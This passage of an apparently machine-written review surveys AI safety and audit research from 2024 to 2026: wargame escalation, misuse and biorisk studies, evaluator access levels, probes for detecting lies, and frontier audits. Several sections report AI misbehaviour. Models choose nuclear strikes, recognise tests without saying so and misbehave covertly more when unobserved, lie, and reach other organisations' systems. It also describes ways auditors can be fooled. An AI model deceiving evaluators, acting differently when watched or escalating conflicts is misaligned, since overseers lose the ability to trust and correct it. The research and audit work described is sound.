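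The models' written reasoning was often alarming. Playing Red, GPT-3.5 proposed a nuclear attack on Purple to remove the threat from Purple's new nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The models' explanations may be unreliable. Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models had learned from books and articles on international relations, which deal more with escalation than de-escalation, but they did not test this. The set-up may also have contributed to the escalation, because the nations had conflicting goals even in the neutral simulations.

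### The same crisis for experts and models

Rivera and colleagues had no human players in their game, so they could not tell whether people would have behaved any better. Two of the researchers, Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider, then worked on a direct comparison for AIES, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). The study recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academic research, and divided them into 48 teams.

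The teams advised a US president during a fictional 2026 crisis in which Chinese militia boats confronted an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. In the first of two moves, the teams set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-controlled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews. In the second move, the teams chose a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

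GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. Each wrote a discussion among six imaginary advisers and then chose from the same 21 actions as the experts.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts, out of 21 | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalating first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | n/a | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
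| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

"About as often" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With only 48 human teams, they could have missed some real differences, so the first column probably overstates the agreement. The column also counts every action equally. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats.

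The experts and all three models changed their advice according to China's attitude. None changed it according to the new weapon's accuracy, and only GPT-3.5 took account of how well the weapon's crew had been trained. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to advise holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to advise letting the new weapon choose targets automatically. Some of the models' choices therefore added to the risk of escalation, while others were more cautious than the experts'.

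Small changes in the instructions had large effects. GPT-3.5 fired on the boats more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American personnel. Longer imaginary discussions also tended to produce more aggressive choices.

The discussions were unconvincing because the imaginary advisers made short statements and almost never disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues called a "farcical harmony". When the researchers described the advisers all as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths, the choices did not change significantly. This is strong evidence against using these models as stand-ins for human players, because a wargame is partly meant to show how different people handle the same crisis.

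Simulations like these can show that a model is capable of a dangerous choice and can compare models under the same rules. They can't show how likely a model is to start a real war, because the rates depend on the list of actions, the goals and the wording. The experts' choices can't be treated as correct answers either, because Lamparth and colleagues designed the crisis to have no best answer, the players knew it was a game, and the sample leaned towards an American point of view. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures should not be applied to current ones. Both groups of researchers described their findings as a reason for caution in giving models military authority, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

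### How likely is a malicious use?

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), an AIES paper, offers a way to judge how likely people are to use a particular AI system for a particular crime. The framework is named after its three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Goldstein worked at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Sastry at OpenAI.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new language model will make invoice fraud more common. In this fraud, a gang emails companies while posing as one of their suppliers and asks them to pay the next invoice into a new bank account.

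At the plausibility stage, testers ask whether the model can do the job at all. They get it to write such an email and answer a suspicious accountant's questions. One convincing conversation is enough to show that it can, but a failure is only weak evidence that it can't. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggested a safety margin, under which a model that comes close would count as able to do the job.

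At the performance stage, researchers ask how well the model does the job compared with the alternatives. What matters to the gang is profit, and a model can be less persuasive than a person but still more profitable. The figures here are invented to show how:

| | Human writer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per company contacted | €3.00 | €0.05 |
| Companies that pay | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
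| Average payment | €500 | €500 |
| Income per company contacted | €5.00 | €2.50 |
| Profit per company contacted | €2.00 | €2.45 |

The model fools half as many accountants, but the gang earns more from each company it contacts and can contact far more companies. A test that measured only persuasiveness would miss this. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that criminals who want money are likely to adopt a technology that substantially cuts their costs.

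Defrauding companies to collect the real figures would be unethical, so Goldstein and Sastry suggested adding AI-written messages to the fake scam emails that many employers already send to train their staff. They also described a field experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only slightly less often than the human-written ones. The experiment measured only how often they replied, and getting a reply is much easier than getting someone to send money.

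At the last stage, researchers look for real cases to learn which criminals use the model, what they use it for, and how often. They might find that a gang still writes the first email by hand and uses the model only to translate replies. The company that runs the model can look for suspicious conversations, journalists can interview fraudsters, and public databases can record incidents. But the most careful criminals are the least likely to appear in any of these records, especially if they run a downloaded model themselves. Evidence also goes out of date. In February 2025, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* reported that few attackers had been seen using such models, but that is weak evidence about the cheaper and more capable ones available now.

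Real cases are still valuable because experts often predict the wrong kind of misuse. Goldstein and Sastry gave an example from the 1980s, when US analysts feared that publishing encryption software would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police.

The framework has no formula for combining the three kinds of evidence. It can't help with a crime nobody has thought of, and it mainly covers people using AI as a tool, rather than AI systems acting by themselves. It also leaves out how bad the harm would be, as CSET pointed out in a summary. That is a serious omission for anyone setting priorities, because an unlikely epidemic may deserve more attention than a very likely invoice fraud.

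### Two routes to biological harm

Most of the evidence on biological weapons has to come from the first two stages, because nobody wants to wait for observed misuse. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the available evidence. The paper came out as a preprint in December 2024 and appeared at FAccT in June 2025. Four of its 13 authors worked at Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models and would have to comply with any rules on biological risk.

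Peppin and colleagues examined two ways AI might increase the danger from biological weapons. A general-purpose language model could help someone find information and plan an attack, or a specialised AI tool built for biological research could help someone design something harmful.

For the first route, the key measure is uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get elsewhere, such as from a search engine. The review covered four studies. In the earliest, Soice and colleagues had small groups of students without scientific training ask chatbots for help, and concluded that the chatbots could make dangerous agents much more accessible. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the study showed that uplift was plausible but did not measure it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation RAND ran the later studies.

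| Study | Participants | Comparison with the internet alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9–12 students | No | Possible uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Number not published | Yes | "Minor uplift", statistical significance unclear |

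The same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in the last three, so any weakness in its methods could affect all of them. More importantly, a result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove there was no uplift, because a study of 45 or 100 people can easily miss a moderate effect.

Peppin and colleagues also argued that getting information is only an early step for an attacker, who would also have to obtain materials, work in a suitable laboratory and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. They knew of no experiment that had measured whether better access to information through a language model made these later steps more likely to succeed.

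Evidence on the second route was thinner still. The specialised tools often made mistakes on tasks they were not designed for, and using them took considerable expertise. Useful data was scarce and expensive, so Peppin and colleagues expected progress to be slow and uneven. They knew of no case of anyone using such a tool to cause harm. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because few people had the skills to try and those who did would be unlikely to announce it.

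Peppin and colleagues concluded that existing AI models did not pose an immediate biological risk and that popular concerns at the time lacked scientific support, but wrote that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible". They wanted researchers to study every step from intention to attack, pay more attention to specialised biological models, and run experiments with proper comparison groups.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

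The best test of that conclusion so far is the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. They worked alone, without instructions or teachers.

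The researchers assigned 76 people at random to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
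| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second was close. In the first comparison, so few people finished the central tasks that the AI group's true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the other group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate.

Other results suggested that AI helped a little. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

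The participants' experience helps explain why the effect was small. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made errors in one that required more specialised analysis. By the end, people in the AI group thought the models were less useful than they had at first, while those without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

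These results support Peppin and colleagues on an important point, since by 2025 leading models were outscoring experts on written biology tests but had not turned novices into competent laboratory workers. The trial is more informative than studies that keep people at a computer, such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which had 57 novices. But the trial did not test trained biologists, who might spot a model's mistakes and use the rest of its advice. It also cannot show what novices could do with the much more capable models released since.

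Developers have become more cautious in judging the risks of their own models. In 2024, OpenAI rated the biological risk from o1-preview and o1-mini as limited, because the models gave experts no new knowledge and could not replace hands-on skill. The next year, several companies added the safeguards described in the *International AI Safety Report*, because they could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help.

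This does not contradict the laboratory trial. Peppin and colleagues looked for proof that the risk was real, while the companies looked for proof that it was absent, and a small study with an uncertain result provides neither. Whether to add safeguards then depends on which mistake would be worse, as in the argument over hypothesis tests and the burden of proof. For a harm on the scale of an epidemic, it makes sense to add them before the evidence is conclusive, as long as they don't block much legitimate research. By late 2026, the claim that biological risk from AI was only a future problem rested on evidence about models that were no longer at the frontier.

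### What rival countries could work on together

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Rivera's wargame, the models made that decision themselves. Two papers at FAccT in June 2025 looked for other topics on which rivals might cooperate. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation, was a lead author of both.

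Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined the dangers of joint research. They asked whether it could:

- make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways
- help a rival catch up or get ahead
- reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power or communications networks
- give a rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software

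They then applied these four tests to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's equipment and security | Easier to share |
| Protocols | A common procedure for reporting AI incidents | A country might shape the rules to suit its own companies | Easier to share |
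| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner might use it to build more powerful AI | Harder to share |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities | The tests might reveal security secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Harder to share |

Protocols were judged favorably because they mostly write down what everyone already knows, and verification because it can confirm a claim without revealing anything else. The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent. Under it, countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with approved cameras of limited resolution.

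The ranking has exceptions. Rivals could safely share software for running tests, or tests for false and biased answers, even though both belong to the harder areas. Joint work on verification hardware could be risky if it required detailed knowledge of each side's chips. The 22 authors reached these judgements by argument and historical comparison. They did not estimate the benefits, so the areas they rank as least dangerous may not be where cooperation would do the most good.

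Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked instead for topics on which the two countries agreed. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, in the original languages, from governments, companies and legal scholars. They rated the overlap on each topic as strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if most of it diverged.

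| Overlap | Risks | Ways to manage them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; users not knowing how a system works | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; bias; weak cybersecurity, including theft of model weights; systems that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Outside audits; licensing; labels for AI-made content; evaluations; red-teaming |
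| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on inputs such as computing power; trial schemes |

American and Chinese documents can differ greatly even where the rating is moderate. American documents treated dangerous chemicals as a national security problem, while one Chinese testing scheme listed them with gambling and pornography as illegal content. American sources favoured outside audits for their independence, but Chinese sources tended to present them as an option for companies that lacked the staff to test their own systems.

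Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security, but Bucknall and colleagues considered this one of the areas that are harder to cooperate on safely. The two positions are compatible if the governments agree on which dangers every developer must test for and what result should stop a release, but keep the tests themselves secret. Such an agreement would be a protocol, and each side would still need a way to verify that the other was following it.

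The comparison also reflects an earlier political situation, since Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024 and much of the American material came from the executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. The dangers that Bucknall and colleagues identified depend less on who is in office, so their four tests are likely to stay useful longer than the list of shared positions.

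## 2025 and 2026: how much access an audit needs

In 2024, researchers debated whether queries were enough for an audit. The European Union then made outside testing part of its rules for the most capable models, so companies had to work out which kinds of access to give, and for how long. The most detailed attempts to answer these questions came out in 2026 as two preprints, one think-tank report and one blog post. None of the four appeared at FAccT or AIES, although Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 FAccT paper on black-box access, helped write one of the preprints.

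### Access under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. According to the announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 13 independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules on new models from August 2026. The experts who led work on its safety chapter expected it to apply to five to 15 companies.

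Companies that sign agree to look for four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also have independent outsiders test the model, unless it is no riskier than one they have already assessed or a proper search finds nobody qualified. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text, lists what the testers should get:

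- Access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, its gradients, its logits (the raw scores behind its output probabilities), its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and a version with the fewest safeguards
- Information, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and past test results
- Time, with at least 20 business days suitable for most risks and methods
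- Enough computing power, staff and engineering help, for example to find software bugs that lower a score

After release, companies must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These requirements include much of what Anderljung and colleagues wanted in 2023.

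Under the glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an outsider is independent only if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer might not qualify. The words "as appropriate" are even more open to interpretation, because a company could take them to mean access to gradients and activations or only the ability to send queries.

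### Three levels of access

In their January 2026 preprint *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to make the wording concrete. They separated three things that people often lump together as "access": what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They then combined these into three access levels (ALs), each including everything in the one before.

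| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, the chain of thought, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, output probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Settings used in the product, methods of the internal tests | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
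| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in capabilities | A release that depends on the results |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues called the three levels black-, grey- and white-box. Their black-box level gives much more access than an ordinary customer's account. They put fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data in the grey-box level, whereas Casper's 2024 paper had classed it as white-box. The term "grey-box access" on its own could therefore refer to very different tests.

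The last row of the table matters most to companies. Charnock and colleagues proposed AL1 as the minimum for complying with the Code, but this may be too low for a new frontier model. The Code calls for "at least state-of-the-art" methods of bringing out a model's abilities and gives fine-tuning, which AL1 doesn't include, as an example. Charnock and colleagues did warn that following best practice might not be enough to comply, that the Code was open to interpretation, and that their levels would need updating.

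Some evaluators got less time than even AL1 requires. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Companies had offered more in other respects. OpenAI had let some outsiders fine-tune models and see output probabilities, and government testers in Britain and the United States had received filter scores and lists of known weaknesses, so Charnock and colleagues thought companies could already provide AL2. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

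### Twenty days to test a model for hacking

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't take over a small company's network without human help. An outside team has 20 business days to check this claim. The team builds a practice network on which an attack takes ten steps, from a stolen password to control of the main server. The figures that follow are invented.

At AL1, the team switches off the filters and uses the version without refusal training. In 50 attempts, the model never gets past the seventh step. Its chain of thought suggests that it is trying and failing rather than refusing. By the rule of three, the team can conclude that the model would succeed in no more than about 6% of attempts like these. The team can also switch the filters back on to find out which requests they block and which the model refuses by itself. A single success would have disproved the developer's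 claim. But the team can't tell whether further training would get the model past the seventh step, or whether the model is hiding what it can do.

AL2 lets the team see the output probabilities. At the seventh step, the model gives a working command a probability of 0.2%, so it would choose that command about once in 500 tries. The chance that 50 attempts would all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.002)^{50} \approx 0.90$$

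An attacker who could repeat the step 1,000 times would have about an 86% chance of getting through it. The team then fine-tunes the model on solved exercises from other networks, after which it completes the whole attack in nine of 50 attempts. The developer's claim is therefore false for anyone who steals the weights or can fine-tune the model, though it might still be true for a customer who can only type prompts. The team can't be sure whether the fine-tuning brought out a hidden skill or taught a new one, but a thief could use the skill either way.

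If the fine-tuned model had failed as well, AL3 would help the team find out why. The developer's transcripts might show that its own engineers reached the ninth step with better tools, in which case the low score reflected the team's software. The activations might contain signs that the model had recognised the practice network as a test. The team could suppress those signs and try again, but would probably run out of time, which is why Charnock and colleagues wanted more than 20 days at this level. Even then, the team couldn't prove that the model was incapable of the attack. Results from a practice network are also a poor guide to how the model would perform against a company whose security staff are watching for intruders.

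With only a week, the team would probably have had to use existing exercises. Charnock and colleagues noted that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Some kinds of access save time, such as access to output probabilities, which give a more precise estimate from fewer attempts. Other gaps in access are harder to make up for, since an evaluator with only black-box access may miss a backdoor even after reading all the training data.

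### Measuring what access is worth

Charnock and colleagues assigned methods to access levels by reading the literature and talking to experts. In a preprint dated November 25, 2026, Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford instead measured how much each increase in access improved an audit. Sarah Cen, one of the three, had earlier argued in work with Rohan Alur that black-box access should be the minimum.

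They varied three resources: access $\ell$, meaning how much of the model's internal calculation the auditor can see; data $n$, the number of queries; and compute $p$, the size of the auditor's own neural network. This network, called a probe, takes the information available to the auditor, $S$, and estimates the property that the auditor wants to know, $\psi$:

$$\hat{\psi} = h(S)$$

For every combination of the three resources, the researchers trained probes on cases with known answers and tested them on new cases. They could then draw lines connecting combinations with equal scores. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can trade access for queries, or the reverse. The paper has no theorems. Its scores are lower bounds because someone might design a better probe.

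They tried this on three tasks. The first was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The second was to catch a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to detect lies by a language model. The score for the last two is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen false case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

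| | Gap between groups | False reports by a developer | Lies by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | 100–3,000 conversations for each model |
| More access | Cut the error by 0.01–0.03 | Raised the average score from about 0.50 to 0.69 | First visible layer added 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less |
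| More data | Cut the error by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Helped little beyond about 100 queries | Added 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them |
| Larger probe | Cut the error by 0.02–0.10 | Rarely helped | Added at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations |

The first result is easy to explain. If $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for person $x$ and $A$ is the person's group, the gap is

$$\Delta = \left| \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0] \right|$$

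This is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs has little need to look inside.

The false reports were harder to catch because the simulated developer chose a similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. A probe given only the yes-or-no answer could therefore do no better than chance. The layer nearest the input was useful because it still carried traces of what the model had really received. But the simulated developer passed on genuine activations from the wrong input, and a more determined one might fabricate a matching set. Goyal and colleagues thought this would be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test it.

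For lie detection, the researchers used conversations in which language models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. With 3,000 conversations and no view of the internal layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With only 100 conversations and a view of one layer, they averaged 0.92, so 30 times as much data did not quite make up for the missing access. With both the extra data and the access, they reached 0.98. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

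The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, in which a model changes its answer under pressure from a situation involving possible harm, the score was close to chance for two models. Here, more access made detection slightly worse. The probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself.

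These results support the 2024 claim that black-box access is insufficient, but only for auditors who have to catch deception, not for those who just need to measure an average. They also suggest that partial access can provide most of the benefit. However, the auditors in this study could only read output scores and internal layers. They had no gradients and couldn't fine-tune the models, so the study didn't test the best-supported argument from 2024, that fine-tuning reveals abilities that prompts miss. It also didn't test for dangerous capabilities.

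Goyal and colleagues recommended that rules specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. This would give auditors and companies more room to negotiate, since a company that refused to show its model's activations could offer more queries instead. But during a real audit, an auditor can't work out how much of one resource makes up for less of another, because the method requires full access and known answers. Researchers would have to work this out in advance on open models and hope that the results carry over.

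### Apollo's case for looking inside

In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* argued that black-box tests for loss of control were becoming unreliable. Apollo published it on its own website, in collaboration with the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Apollo specialises in deception by AI models and tests models for frontier developers before release, so it would benefit directly from the access it recommended.

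Apollo's argument starts from Bengio and colleagues' point that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators usually look for signs of this in the chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic examined the internal state of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of this unwritten recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the model's written reasoning mentioned the test in 0.8%.

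Apollo also described an experiment it had run with OpenAI on the company's o3 model. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that o3's belief about being in a test affected its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that audits need white-box access, because the researchers only had to edit the model's written reasoning. An ordinary API doesn't allow such edits, but a company could allow them without exposing activations.

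Apollo made three recommendations. First, evaluators should be able to see the model's chain of thought and activations, fine-tune it, and test a version with fewer safeguards. Second, if a company can suppress a model's recognition of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. Anthropic had suppressed this recognition in two models by altering their activations, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Third, outsiders should have the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

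The third recommendation is the most practical, because nobody has to settle in advance how much access every audit needs. If a company relies on activations to argue that its model is safe, an outsider needs them to check the argument. But a company could reduce the access it has to give outsiders by doing less testing itself, so the rule would work best alongside a fixed minimum.

Apollo wanted activations to count as part of the "state of the art" under the Code. Four months earlier, Charnock and colleagues had placed them in AL3, beyond the state of the art. The difference could matter legally because the Code repeatedly refers to that standard.

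The results from Goyal and colleagues partly support Apollo's argument, because access to one internal layer made lies much easier to detect. But a probe that recognises one kind of deception may fail on another, and evaluators most need to find unfamiliar kinds. Apollo's claim that a clean black-box result may be misleading is therefore better supported than its suggestion that white-box methods can fix the problem.

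### What could go wrong, and how to prevent it

Companies often give security as their reason for limiting access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to identify the risks of each kind of access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published their report in May with support from Google. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from frontier developers and companies that evaluate models.

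The report's main table rates eight kinds of access against eight risks. The version here shows five of the risks, and a dash means the researchers considered the risk not applicable.

| Access to | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
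| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The other three risks are stolen login details, access that continues after the evaluation ends, and use of the model to cause harm. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an attack is likely. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues described as indicative.

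They concluded that the ability to change a model's internals was the riskiest kind of access, while queries and test results carried the lowest overall risk. Queries still carry some risk, because someone could use a large number of answers to train a copy of the model. This weakens the case for treating only black-box access as safe.

The table is too coarse for some decisions. It puts activations and weights in the same row, so readers can't tell much from the high rating for theft about the risk of the de facto white-box access that Casper had proposed, in which the weights stay on the company's servers. The main table also marks stolen login details as not applicable to tools and connections, but another table in the report links the two.

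There is little evidence that evaluators have caused harm. The closest example is Meta's LLaMA, whose weights appeared on a file-sharing network after the company gave them to approved researchers in 2023. Most of the other examples involve contractors, competitors or ordinary hackers. Hurel and colleagues acknowledged that some of the threats were hypothetical and that companies disclosed few incidents.

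They proposed three kinds of safeguards. Technical ones include secure computing environments that block file exports, hardware security keys, and logins that expire automatically. Procedural ones include vetting evaluators, training them in security, and reviewing records of their sessions. Contracts could require evaluators to destroy data afterwards, report breaches, and tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. Developers would be responsible for the technical measures and share responsibility for most of the others with the evaluators.

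Many of these measures are already common in cybersecurity, and expiring login details would not burden evaluators. Reviewing session records is more difficult because, although it could reveal an attempt to steal a model, it would also let the company see the evaluators' questions and tune its model to pass. Under the EU Code, companies may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. A company that followed RUSI's advice would have to obtain that permission first or find a way to detect theft without reading the tests.

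## 2026: audits of frontier developers in practice

Secure rooms and expiring logins protect a model while outsiders test it, but they don't show auditors how the company itself uses the model. By 2026, frontier developers were relying on their most capable models to write code and help with AI research. Demand for wider scrutiny rose after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had found one of its four cases only while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the non-profit evaluator. By the end of September the US Senate was holding a hearing called "Rogue AI", where METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

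### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defined a full audit of a frontier developer as a rigorous outside check on whether the developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. The auditor would need "deep, secure access to non-public information", a requirement under which *Gender Shades* would not count as an audit.

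The 48 authors include several who had published on audits at FAccT or AIES, such as Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani. Others worked for METR, Apollo Research or AVERI, which carry out such assessments or campaign for them, so some authors were describing a market for their employers' services. Not every author endorsed every claim.

Under the proposal, auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. They would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its software. For example, if a developer claimed to monitor every agent its staff use and investigate any alarm, an auditor would have to look at the records and talk to the people on duty, because testing the model can't show whether anyone reads the alarms.

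Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AALs differ from the access levels in the EU debate, which describe what an evaluator can do with a model.

| Level | What the auditor could conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly whether a particular system has the properties claimed, if the company's information is right | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
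| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its risks as a whole, with less reliance on its own statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The same across the full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

In the monitoring example, an AAL-1 auditor might confirm that the alarm works on the agents the company provided. At AAL-2, the auditor could also find out whether staff respond to it. An auditor would need AAL-4 to rule out that the company had left some agents off the list. Every audit available today therefore depends on some honesty from the company, and an auditor who reports a clean result should disclose this.

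Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding about the alarm might lapse when the company replaces the model that reads the agents' logs. They also proposed an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees auditors of American public companies.

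In early 2026, METR piloted a company-wide assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering the risks from agents used in-house (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that, for risks from misaligned models, repeating such an assessment periodically was much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale.

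### Evaluators with a desk in the building

After leading the January preprint on access levels, Jacob Charnock wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* with Williams and colleagues (2026). The paper defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work this way in banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses.

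When evaluators work on site, sensitive material can stay in the building, which makes it easier to protect than in a remote test. Evaluators can also ask the engineer who built the system about an odd result, and see how a safeguard works alongside the company's real software and routines. If something goes wrong later, they will already be familiar with the company's systems.

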